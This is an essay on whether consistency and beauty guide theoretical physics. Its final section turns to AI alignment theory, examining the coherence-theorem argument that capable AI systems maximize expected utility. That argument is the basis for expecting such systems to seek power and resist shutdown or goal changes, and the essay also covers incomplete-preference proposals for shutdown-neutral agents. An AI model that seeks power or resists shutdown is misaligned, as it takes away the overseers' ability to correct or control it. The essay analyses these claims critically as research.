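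Amplitudes with infinitely many spins also appear in theories that combine gravity with a gauge force. Chiang, Huang and Weng (2026), in *Cornering the Heterotic String*, find a family of them that pass the same six-particle tests as the heterotic string, as far as the calculation goes. Unitarity allows a narrow band of values for the leading constants. The heterotic string is close to one edge of this band, and the simplest infinite-spin amplitude is close to the other. The constant that separates them is about 20 percent larger for the heterotic string. To exclude the infinite-spin amplitudes, Chiang and colleagues assume a minimum mass that depends on the spin. String theory has this property, but they do not derive it from consistency at low energies.

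## Do consistency and beauty differ in kind?

The arguments for the uniqueness of string theory relied on both contradictions and a preference for economy, but anyone could separate the two by asking what goes wrong without each assumption. Some physicists and philosophers doubt that this always works. Weinberg thought a theory is beautiful when nothing in it can be changed, which makes beauty look like a sign of consistency. Crowther and Linnemann question whether physicists should insist even on consistency. The philosopher James McAllister argued that scientists find whatever has worked before beautiful, which would make beauty a kind of evidence.

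Each of them is partly right. Consistency and beauty still differ in what a violation proves, but this difference is much less informative about how physicists find good theories.

### What a contradiction proves

A theory that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement, but an ugly theory may be true in every detail. The art critic Roger Fry made a similar point in a passage that Physics Today (2010) reprinted. He wrote that people can demonstrate that a scientific relation is inevitable whether or not it gives them pleasure, while harmony in art exists only if someone feels it.

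*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* lists symmetries, unification, renormalizability and unitarity together as fruitful guides. They may well belong together as guides, but giving up unitarity leaves a physicist with no usable predictions. A physicist who gives up unification still has a theory, with three forces instead of one.

A theory can still be useful despite a contradiction. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus as classical mechanics requires but, contrary to classical electromagnetism, does not radiate while it stays in an allowed orbit. The energy of the nth orbit is −13.6/n² electronvolts. An electron falling from the third orbit to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which matched existing measurements. Philosophers disagree about whether the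 model was strictly inconsistent, since Bohr specified where the classical law did not apply. He could not explain the exception, but physicists used the model for twelve years while they looked for something better, and they would have lost a great deal by rejecting it in 1913.

Crowther and Linnemann distinguish three roles that a principle can play in such cases. A guiding principle helps a theorist find a theory and may be discarded afterwards. A postulate remains part of the finished theory. A criterion of acceptance is a reason to reject any theory that violates it, unless there is strong evidence in the theory's favour. Mach's principle, which in Einstein's version held that matter completely determines the geometry of space and time, was a guiding principle. It guided Einstein to general relativity, which turned out not to obey it.

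Crowther and Linnemann's main target is UV completion, the demand that a theory of quantum gravity make predictions at all energies, however high. Most theories of classical physics meet this demand, and physicists have replaced them anyway. Crowther and Linnemann argue that quantum gravity has to meet it only if quantum gravity and the Standard Model together are the final theory of nature. Many physicists who want UV completion also hope for a single theory that would replace both, so they have little reason to expect the two to be final.

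Crowther and Linnemann then extend the argument to mathematical consistency. They call it a "bold assumption" that consistent theories can describe the world, and think past success is its best support. But the inconsistency they have in mind is the appearance of infinities in quantum field theory before renormalization. Classical electrodynamics has a similar defect, because the field of a point charge contains infinite energy, yet engineers rely on the theory. A theory with this defect is poorly defined at very short distances, but it need not contradict itself at the energies where physicists apply it. So their argument gives no reason to believe a theory that contradicts itself where it is meant to apply.

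They also point out that UV completion can conflict with unitarity. Adding certain terms to the equations of general relativity makes gravity renormalizable, but the usual calculation then contains a ghost, like the one in massive gravity. Nobody proposes accepting probabilities slightly above one in exchange for good behaviour at high energies, as one would expect if unitarity were only a strong preference. Theorists who pursue this approach instead try to show that the ghost leaves the probabilities intact, so they treat renormalizability as desirable but unitarity as required.

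### Beauty as rigidity

Weinberg compared the Standard Model to a piece of music in which one would not change a note, describing the beauty of a theory that leaves no room for adjustment. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1993), he contrasts Newton's law of gravity with Einstein's. Newton could have replaced the inverse square of the distance with an inverse cube, if the planets' motions had required it, without disturbing the rest of his mechanics, whereas general relativity allows no such change. In an interview with the television series Closer to Truth, Weinberg said that a theory is beautiful if one can see that nobody has "jiggered" it to fit the data, and that no existing theory is entirely beautiful in this sense.

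If every change to a theory leads to a contradiction, a physicist who knows the theory well may feel that it could not be otherwise, and that feeling would reflect a real property of the theory. This account is attractive because it also explains why experts so often agree.

Weinberg found a weakness in his own best example. In *Physics and History* (1998), he writes that general relativity follows almost uniquely from the equivalence of gravity and inertia, but that Einstein also had to assume second-order equations. These contain rates of change and the rates at which those rates change, but no higher derivatives. Einstein had no principle to justify this assumption. Physicists were used to such equations, and they are the easiest to solve.

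The uniqueness of Einstein's equations depends mainly on the assumption that they are second-order. David Lovelock proved in 1971 that, in four dimensions, second-order equations built only from the geometry of spacetime must take Einstein's form if they are to conserve energy and momentum. Without the restriction to second order, infinitely many further terms are possible. General relativity looks inevitable partly because astronomers cannot detect the effects of these terms. Weinberg explains that Einstein's choice succeeded because the extra terms have almost no effect at large distances. If they became important at the size of an atomic nucleus, about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, dimensional analysis suggests that their relative effect on the Earth's orbit would be less than 10⁻⁵².

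Lovelock's theorem also allows a term that Einstein left out in 1915, the cosmological constant. He added it in 1917 to keep his model of the universe from expanding or contracting. Two years later he complained that it gravely damaged the theory's formal beauty, and he dropped it after astronomers showed that the universe expands. Physicists brought it back when astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. So the principles of general relativity permitted a significant change to the theory, and Einstein's sense of beauty misled him about it.

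Physicists can also disagree about how rigid the same theory is. Branahl quotes a 2002 lecture in which Stephen Hawking called the Standard Model "ugly and ad hoc" because its particles fall into seemingly arbitrary groups and it contains 24 numbers that nobody can derive. Weinberg was looking at the form of the forces, which the gauge group fixes, while Hawking was looking mainly at the constants, most of which the gauge group does not determine.

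Rigidity also doesn't guarantee truth. Ten-dimensional supergravity with the gauge group SO(32) is about as rigid as a theory can be, and there is no evidence that it describes the world.

### Wilczek's defence of symmetry

Frank Wilczek, who shared a Nobel Prize for showing that the strong force weakens at high energies, objected to Hossenfelder's book in his *Physics Today* review, *Has elegance betrayed physics?* (Wilczek, 2018). He writes that symmetry is at the core of the Standard Model and helped physicists discover it. He adds that, outside particle physics, modern cosmology assumes very simple initial conditions, and beautiful ideas from topology have inspired much research on materials. He concludes that physics needs "more beautiful ideas, not fewer".

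Gauge symmetry is an ambiguous example because it makes the fastest-growing terms in W boson scattering cancel, which gives theorists good reason to require it whether or not they find it beautiful. A better example for Wilczek is the approximate symmetry that Murray Gell-Mann used to classify particles that interact through the strong force, because a world without it would still be consistent. The symmetry arranged one group of these particles in four rows, and experimenters had seen the particles in three of them. With modern measurements, the masses in those three rows are about 1232, 1385 and 1533 MeV. The steps are nearly equal, so the missing particle should have a mass of about 1680 MeV. Gell-Mann predicted the particle in 1962, and experimenters found it in 1964 at 1672 MeV.

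The prediction therefore counts against the idea that only contradictions lead to discoveries. But Gell-Mann had found the pattern in measurements of many particles. Branahl regards a symmetry that emerges this way as a better sign of truth than one that theorists impose from the start, as they did in supersymmetry and grand unification.

The imposed symmetries also show that a theory can be simple if we count its principles but complicated if we count its particles. A grand unified theory based on the group SO(10) has one force instead of three, but 45 gauge bosons instead of 12. Supersymmetry adds one principle but doubles the number of particles and can add up to 105 free constants. Checking for contradictions cannot settle which count matters.

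Wilczek thinks that Hossenfelder's real target is self-satisfaction, which lets theorists lose touch with experiment. This fairly describes the worst cases, such as the proposal that a sufficiently good idea does not need testing. It fits less well with the theorists who used naturalness to predict superpartners at the LHC, because they exposed their ideas to a test. Their mistake was having too much confidence in naturalness beforehand.

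### Dirac's equation

Paul Dirac is the physicist people quote most often in favour of beauty. Asked about his equation for the electron, he replied "I found it beautiful", according to the Templeton Foundation's *How beauty leads us to scientific truth though not always*. But he started looking for the equation to satisfy a demand for consistency that later turned out to be unnecessary.

Special relativity relates a particle's energy E to its momentum p and mass m by E² = p² + m², in units where the speed of light is 1. Physicists had already turned this into a quantum equation, now called the Klein–Gordon equation. In Schrödinger's theory, the squared magnitude of the wave gives the probability of finding the particle at each point. The corresponding quantity for a Klein–Gordon wave φ is proportional to E|φ|². Because E² = p² + m² allows negative E, this quantity can be negative, so it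 cannot be a probability.

In 1928 Dirac avoided the problem with an equation that contains E only to the first power:

E = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + βm

Squaring this gives back E² = p² + m² only if each of the four coefficients squares to 1 and the product of any two changes sign when their order is reversed, so that α₁α₂ = −α₂α₁. Ordinary numbers cannot meet these conditions, but four-by-four matrices can. The electron's wave then has four components, and the probability is the sum of their squared magnitudes, which is never negative. The equation also gave the electron's spin and the strength of its magnetism (apart from small loop corrections that Schwinger later calculated), though Dirac had put in neither.

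The solutions with negative energy remained. In 1930 Dirac suggested that electrons already fill all of these states, and that an empty state would behave like a positively charged particle. He hoped at first that this particle was the proton. Others pointed out that it had to be as light as the electron, so in 1931 Dirac predicted a new particle instead. Carl Anderson found the particle, now called the positron, in 1932.

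Two years later Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed that the Klein–Gordon equation is sound if φ is a quantum field. The troublesome quantity is then the density of electric charge, which is negative wherever there are more antiparticles than particles. The equation describes pions and the Higgs boson. It also implies that charged particles of spin 0 have antiparticles. Dirac's explanation of antiparticles cannot apply to them, because it requires filled states, and any number of spin-0 particles can share a state.

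Dirac had found three statements that could not all be true: the Klein–Gordon equation describes the particle, the wave gives the probability of finding exactly one particle, and probabilities are never negative. He gave up the first, while Pauli and Weisskopf gave up the second because collisions with enough energy create pairs of particles. No one gave up the third. Dirac's demand therefore combined a real consistency requirement with a false premise, and a physicist who applied it strictly would have concluded that particles of spin 0 cannot exist.

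Dirac's equation was right for electrons because electrons have spin 1/2. He was trying to remove a contradiction, so his success is not clear evidence for beauty as a guide. It also does not show that a consistency argument must be sound to lead to a discovery.

### Yang, Mills and Pauli

In 1954 Yang and Mills published a theory even though it seriously conflicted with observation. Yang described how this happened in a *National Science Review* interview, *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang* (Poo and Chao, 2019).

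As a graduate student in Chicago, Yang wanted a general principle for the interactions of the many new particles that experimenters were finding. He thought that gauge symmetry, which explained electromagnetism, might provide it. He tried to apply the idea to isotopic spin, a symmetry that treats the proton and the neutron as two states of one particle. Its transformations form the group SU(2), and the result of combining them depends on their order. Between 1947 and 1954 he tried three or four times to build the theory, and each time the formulas became hopelessly complicated.

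In electromagnetism, the electric and magnetic fields come from differences between the rates of change of the potentials, ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ, where μ and ν label directions in space and time. For SU(2) each potential becomes a vector B with three components. If a physicist rotates these vectors by a different amount at each point, the same formula produces unwanted terms. While Yang and Mills were sharing an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory, they tried adding a product of two potentials:

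F_μν = ∂_μB_ν − ∂_νB_μ + g B_μ × B_ν

Here g is the strength of the force. The extra product cancelled all the unwanted terms. "The cancellation was so beautiful we knew we had hit a gold mine," Yang told Poo and Chao.

The theory seemed to require massless particles with electric charge. Photons would produce such particles in pairs very easily, but nobody had seen any. Adding a mass by hand would destroy the symmetry. Pauli had met the same problem in similar work, which he did not publish. When Yang lectured on the theory at Princeton in February 1954, Pauli pressed him about the problem. Yang and Mills spent several more months on the mass without success, but published the theory anyway in *Conservation of Isotopic Spin and Isotopic Gauge Invariance* (Yang and Mills, 1954).

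Yang gave Poo and Chao two reasons for the decision. One was that the theory was "very very beautiful". The other was that field theory as a whole was not mathematically defined and suffered from infinities, so later work on it might also remove this difficulty. The second reason is a sensible argument about premises, but people who tell the story as a triumph of beauty usually omit it. Yang and Mills were also deciding only whether to publish. In Crowther and Linnemann's terms, they used beauty as a guiding principle, while Pauli applied a criterion of acceptance to a theory that was not ready for one.

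Pauli's objection was sound but incomplete. The theory became acceptable only after two decades of work by others on quantization and the origin of mass, according to *Chen Ning Yang Retrospective* (2025). Even then, it applied to the weak and strong forces, not to isotopic spin. The Higgs field breaks the symmetry of the weak force, but the symmetry of the strong force is intact, according to CERN Courier's account of Yang's work. The strong force does have massless charged particles, the gluons, which carry colour instead of electric charge and never appear alone because the force confines them.

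Yang's taste was less reliable the next time. He told Poo and Chao that his big mistake in physics came in the 1960s, when he dismissed symmetry breaking, the idea that solved the mass problem for the weak force.

The beauty that Yang saw in the cancellation is close to what Weinberg meant by rigidity, because the symmetry determines the added term. But in 1954 nothing required the symmetry itself. In the early 1970s, several theorists showed that if spin-1 particles interact with one another, and their scattering respects unitarity at high energies while the forces stay weak, the theory must essentially be of the Yang–Mills type. The 1954 theory was unchanged, but this derivation showed that local symmetry, which had begun as an attractive idea, was a consistency requirement given those premises.

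### How standards of beauty change

McAllister explains such preferences by an "aesthetic induction", in which scientists come to value a feature roughly in proportion to the success of the theories that had it. A new theory that lacks the familiar features looks ugly, but if it succeeds, scientists gradually learn to admire its features. In astronomy, circular orbits were the standard of beauty until Kepler's ellipses proved more accurate. Butterfield notes that Weinberg and Wilczek both told Hossenfelder they were sympathetic to this view.

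If McAllister is right, physicists' sense of beauty summarizes their experience and deserves some weight. It should be less reliable the more a theory departs from earlier ones. Physicists' former attachment to renormalizability fits this pattern, since it grew out of the success of electrodynamics, even though they regarded it as a technical requirement. Weinberg drew a similar lesson from general relativity and advised physicists to be most wary of their most successful ideas.

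Branahl is more pessimistic. He argues that mathematics is a dependable guide because it has worked the same way for centuries, while ideas of simplicity keep changing. Newton simplified the world by tracing many phenomena to one force, and Leibniz by looking for general principles. Particle physicists once hoped for a short list of particles and now hope for a short list of symmetries. Nobody can say which idea of simplicity the next successful theory will satisfy. This is a good objection to using simplicity to decide what is true. It does not rule out using simplicity to decide what to try first, and Branahl accepts some preference for symmetrical theories at that stage.

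Dardashti and colleagues describe a "life cycle" that applies to principles of every kind. A principle may have a prehistory, in which support for it builds up. Scientists then elevate it, which protects it to some degree from challenge even if it is still a conjecture. They may also formalize it, generalize it and eventually challenge it. Einstein openly elevated the principle of relativity in 1905, when he called it a conjecture and then made it a prerequisite of his theory.

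The perfect cosmological principle, which Fred Hoyle relied on in 1948, requires the universe to look the same at all times as well as in all places. Dardashti and colleagues cite it as an example of a metaphysical commitment about how the universe should be. Most physicists gave it up after astronomers discovered the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from a hot early universe, in 1965.

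The life cycle is useful for history, but it does not separate constraints from preferences, because both the absence of gauge anomalies and naturalness went through elevation and formalization. A formal version of a principle lets physicists check which theories obey it, but they need a separate argument to learn what is wrong with the theories that don't. Such an argument exists for gauge anomalies, while the one for naturalness depends on a choice of prior beliefs.

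### Counting the successes

Both sides in arguments about beauty usually rely on examples they have chosen. Scientific American's *Truth and beauty in science* agrees with the science writer Philip Ball that the successes of beauty are anecdotal. Hossenfelder's list of beautiful failures in Erraticus is anecdotal too. A test of whether beauty is a guide to truth would have to count how many beautiful theories failed and how many ugly ones succeeded, with beauty judged by the standards of people who did not yet know the outcome.

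The record of surviving theories can make beauty seem a better guide than it is. Suppose physicists propose 1000 theories, half of them seem beautiful, and 5 percent of each half turn out to be right. Beauty is then useless as a guide, but the textbooks contain the 25 beautiful successes and leave out the 475 beautiful failures. If physicists later learn to admire the 25 ugly successes, as McAllister would expect, all 50 surviving theories will look beautiful.

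A flexible theory can also seem more successful than it is. Branahl observes that supersymmetry impressed physicists by offering several unexpected benefits, including a candidate for dark matter. But each benefit required suitable values of the theory's constants, and there were so many constants to choose that some successes were likely even if the theory was false.

The record of consistency arguments is just as selective. Popular histories include Dirac and the Higgs boson more often than Landau's case against quantum field theory or the supposed proof that gravitons cannot have mass. But physicists can judge a consistency argument without relying on that record, by checking its derivation and each premise, as they eventually did with massive gravity. The claim that beauty leads to truth has no derivation to check, so its support would have to come from a success rate, which nobody has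 measured.

Social scientists have measured what physicists believe about the matter. Spencer (2022), in *Beauty is truth*, describes a survey of physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Between May and September 2021, the researchers contacted 22,840 scientists at 233 universities and institutes, and 3442 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 15.2 percent. They presented the project as a study of work and well-being so that it would not attract mainly people who care about beauty. Ritz and Vaidyanathan, in *Aha = wow*, give the answers for physicists, and Vaidyanathan, in *Beauty in Science*, gives two of the corresponding figures for all respondents:

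| Statement | Physicists who agree | Physicists who disagree | All who agree | All who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth | 35% | 34% | 27% | 34% |
| Elegant theories are more likely to be correct than inelegant ones | 23% | 42% | 23% | 39% |
| Beauty in equations matters more than agreement with experiment | 8% | 77% | – | – |

The last statement is a maxim of Dirac's. Spencer and Vaidyanathan report slightly different figures for it, with 9 percent agreeing and 70 percent disagreeing, and also attribute them to physicists. Those figures may instead describe all respondents, as Vaidyanathan's do in the other two rows. Either way, very few physicists accept the maxim.

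These answers support Butterfield's main disagreement with Hossenfelder. He thinks physicists treat beauty as a fallible guide shaped by history, and that she makes them sound more naive than they are. CFCUL's *A beautiful quest*, a summary of the same research, likewise reports that most scientists consider beauty provisionally useful, neither a reliable guide nor a liability. But the survey covered physicists of every kind, and the small minority who work on theories beyond the Standard Model could have quite different views.

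Scientists' statements about a general maxim may also differ from how they react to their own work. In the same survey, 42 percent of all respondents said that encountering beauty in their work gives them more confidence in their results, and 13 percent said it makes them think they should check the work again.

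## Applying the test to alignment theory: must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

One claim in AI alignment theory needs its derivation and premises checked in the same way as a consistency argument in physics. Since about 2007, many alignment researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Roughly, this means it acts as if it scores every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest average score. They expect such a system to gather power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. They have often presented the claim about expected utility as following from theorems.

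### The theorem and its four axioms

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If an agent gives outcome x the utility u(x), the expected utility of a lottery is

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit this formula, for some choice of u, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

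| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to rank two options |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, adding the same chance of Z to both does not change this | Valuing certainty for its own sake |
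| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | An outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable |

The proof constructs utilities from the agent's preferences. It assigns the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. For any outcome B in between, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. That p is the utility of B. If p is 0.7, an even chance of B or C has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent must be indifferent between that lottery and one that yields A with probability 0.35 and otherwise C.

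The theorem concerns only the pattern of preferences, so an agent can satisfy its four axioms without calculating any utilities. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses these axioms as criteria for whether language models are rational.

### A money pump

Theorists use a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss, to show that the axioms express more than a taste about how a rational agent should look. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to act on each preference. It starts with C. It pays a cent to swap C for B, a second cent to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again and three cents less, and repeating the cycle a thousand times would cost it $30.

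The agent could have kept both C and its money. Decision theorists call a strategy "dominated" if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that an agent without such vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. He opens by asking why an AI would care which formalism is popular among academics, and answers that a large family of theorems supports expected utility from different directions and that no rival has comparable support.

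The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), summarizes the usual argument in three steps:

1. Coherence theorems establish that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless a theorist can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So theorists will be able to represent such systems as maximizing expected utility.

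### Any behaviour maximizes something

The argument depends on what the agent's preferences are about. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah turned this into a general objection in 2018. If a utility function can assign values to whole histories of the universe, then for any behaviour there is a function that assigns 1 to the histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes one such function. The claim that an agent maximizes some utility function is therefore consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the agent will seek power.

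Shah accepts that for a particular system it is often obvious which resources are limited, and that coherence arguments then have real content. He objects to the abstract argument that goes from a system's intelligence to its being dangerous without any assumption about which resources are limited.

### What the theorems establish

Thornley rejects the first of the three steps. He went through the theorems that alignment researchers had cited and found that none of them supports it.

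| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | No connection to losses |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | No connection to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can exploit an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
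| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Restricts beliefs, with no connection to losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money pumps do involve losses, so they might fill the gap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for each axiom. But these arguments need further assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices, and the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. The continuity argument concerns an agent that will pay a fixed price, say one cent, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of some outcome. This is not a sure loss, and it could be sensible if the outcome is terrible enough.

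### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always picks an option when it has to choose, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot as soon as it contains an extra dollar. The other, which Thornley calls a preferential gap, violates completeness. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

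The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps. Suppose an agent owns the egg and knows it will be offered two trades. It can first swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album and one dollar for the egg. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it might accept both and end up with the egg but one dollar poorer.

Its preferences don't force it to accept both, however. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a rule of never choosing an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, it then keeps the album rather than paying a dollar to get the egg back. The agent loses nothing by this, because it did not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

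Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if B is worse than A, so that the rule forbids B, and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. Since both remaining options are worse than A, an agent that looked ahead would never have given A up.

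Gustafsson has another money pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to compel every step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. Thornley's rule violates this assumption. A philosopher can defend the assumption as a norm of rationality, but an argument about AI has to show that advanced systems will in fact disregard the options they turned down earlier. A system that remembers its choices has a good reason to take those options into account.

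Avoiding losses is not quite enough, because an agent can also miss a sure gain. Suppose the second offer is the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences trade only for things it strictly prefers. That agent would refuse the album and so never get the extra dollar. Thornley's rule, taken literally, does not prevent this either, because it covers only options the agent has already turned down.

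*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) solves the problem with a rule for choosing among whole plans. At each point, the agent looks at the plans that are still acceptable and rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them when judged from an earlier point. The article proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. Such agents are also of practical interest because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

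An agent's preferences can have gaps and still be orderly. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. The agent prefers one option to another only if every member of the set ranks it higher. Suppose one utility function gives the egg 10 and the album 8, a second gives the egg 8 and the album 10, and a dollar adds 0.1 to either. Both functions rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg, but they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, even with a dollar added to either one.

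### The replies

Yudkowsky responded to Thornley's post with two short arguments. The first was the circular money pump, in which the agent pays a penny per trade. The second was that if an agent cannot compare two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He wrote that this, together with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem.

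Thornley answered that the circular pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity, and that an agent following his rule would object to the swap. Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent to everything, so its preferences are complete. He restated the egg-and-album pattern in abstract form but did not describe a realistic system.

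Thornley is right about the logic. A single agent that avoids every sure loss refutes a claim about all agents, and Yudkowsky did not produce a series of trades that defeats the rule. Yudkowsky's request for an example is still reasonable, since alignment researchers care about the systems people are likely to build.

Other commenters found real weaknesses. One considered an agent that turns down an option for a gamble and gets an unlucky result. For example, suppose it turns down $50 for an even chance of $200 or nothing, and gets nothing. If someone then offers it $49, the original rule forbids it to accept, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has not learned the result of any gamble in the meantime.

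Another commenter defended transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to move to B and another to move to A. Thornley replied that an agent who knew about the later offers would take A at once. The commenter pointed out that the agent would then pay a penny for A to avoid the offers that come with C. Thornley called this behaviour irrational, though not dominated. He also conceded that he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems will know which trades are coming. An agent that doesn't know can end up paying for A when it could have had it for free, so there may be reason to expect transitive preferences.

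A different worry is that the agent's preferences will gradually become complete. Once it has given up the album for the egg, it must refuse the album minus a dollar, as if it preferred the egg. After enough such choices, an observer might be unable to tell the agent from an ordinary maximizer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the trammelling concern. The paper proves that, for agents that do not know what choices lie ahead, no such change occurs unless new options appear, and that some gaps in their preferences remain however many choices they face.

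For agents that do know, the article argues that settling on a plan is not the same as acquiring a preference. If a mule cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule did not prefer hay. Critics reply that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent commits to a complete plan. Whether neutrality survives that first choice matters a good deal to anyone who wants a system to stay neutral about being shut down.

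The most important reply is that an agent without gaps is simpler. For any agent with gaps, a theorist can construct an equally capable agent without them, and the second agent needs no special rule or memory of past refusals. Developers who search for capable systems might therefore end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer even if no theorem requires it. Thornley accepts that this could well be right. He is arguing against a different claim, that a capable agent which starts out with gaps will remove them to avoid losses.

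### Impossible or merely costly

Deriving the contradiction, the first step of the procedure, gives a different result here than it did in physics. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, but a programmer could easily write an incoherent agent, one with circular preferences that pays a cent for every swap and keeps trading forever. Such an agent cannot act on each of its preferences whenever someone offers the trade and also avoid a sure loss.

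Physicists ask at what energy a theory fails, and the corresponding question here is how often the agent meets exploitable offers. An agent that would lose three cents on each lap of a trading cycle loses nothing if nobody offers the trades, but a competitor who can offer a million of them every second could ruin it. The researcher Katja Grace made this point when she wrote that coherence arguments imply a "force" for goal-directed behaviour and noted that the damaging situations may never arise.

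Even if all four axioms hold, they allow any utility function. A system could maximize human welfare, the number of paperclips, or its chance of being switched off. Predicting that it will seek power requires a further premise about what it values.

The premises also differ greatly in strength. The case against circular preferences is good for an agent that cares about money and about what it ends up holding. The case for completeness requires the agent to ignore options it has turned down, and for continuity there is no sure loss at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) even recommends giving up both of these axioms to make AI systems safer. (With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.)

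The argument that maximizers are simpler resembles naturalness, because it relies on a judgement about which of several possible systems is more likely. It is easier to test than naturalness, though, because developers train many AI systems and researchers can check whether training favors simple preferences, while physicists can observe only one set of physical laws.

Yudkowsky's claim that expected utility has no serious rival also depends on which alternatives are considered. The complete class theorem assumes complete preferences, so it does not cover agents that cannot rank some options against each other. Nau's model, which represents such an agent's preferences with a set of utilities, is a well-defined alternative that the theorem does not exclude.

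Expected-utility maximization is therefore not a binding constraint on capable agents. We can still predict that training and selection should tend to remove incoherence that wastes resources, because developers work hard to make systems competent and discard wasteful ones. But comparing every pair of options for consistency takes computation, so a system may keep an inconsistency that hurts its performance in few training situations.

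### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" and presenting each pair in both orders.

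To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly from one question to the next, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula fitted the larger models better. The chance that three randomly selected outcomes formed a circle fell below 1 percent in the largest ones, whereas coin flips would produce a circle 25 percent of the time. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

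One of their results points the other way. They asked models to choose between $1000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply at first and more slowly later, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. Suppose such an agent divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It values $1080 next month at $982, so it takes $1000 today instead. But if the two payments are 12 and 13 months away, it values the $1000 at $455 and the $1080 at $470, so it chooses to wait. If its curve stays the same as the dates approach, it will change its mind, and someone could charge it once to switch to the later payment and again to switch back.

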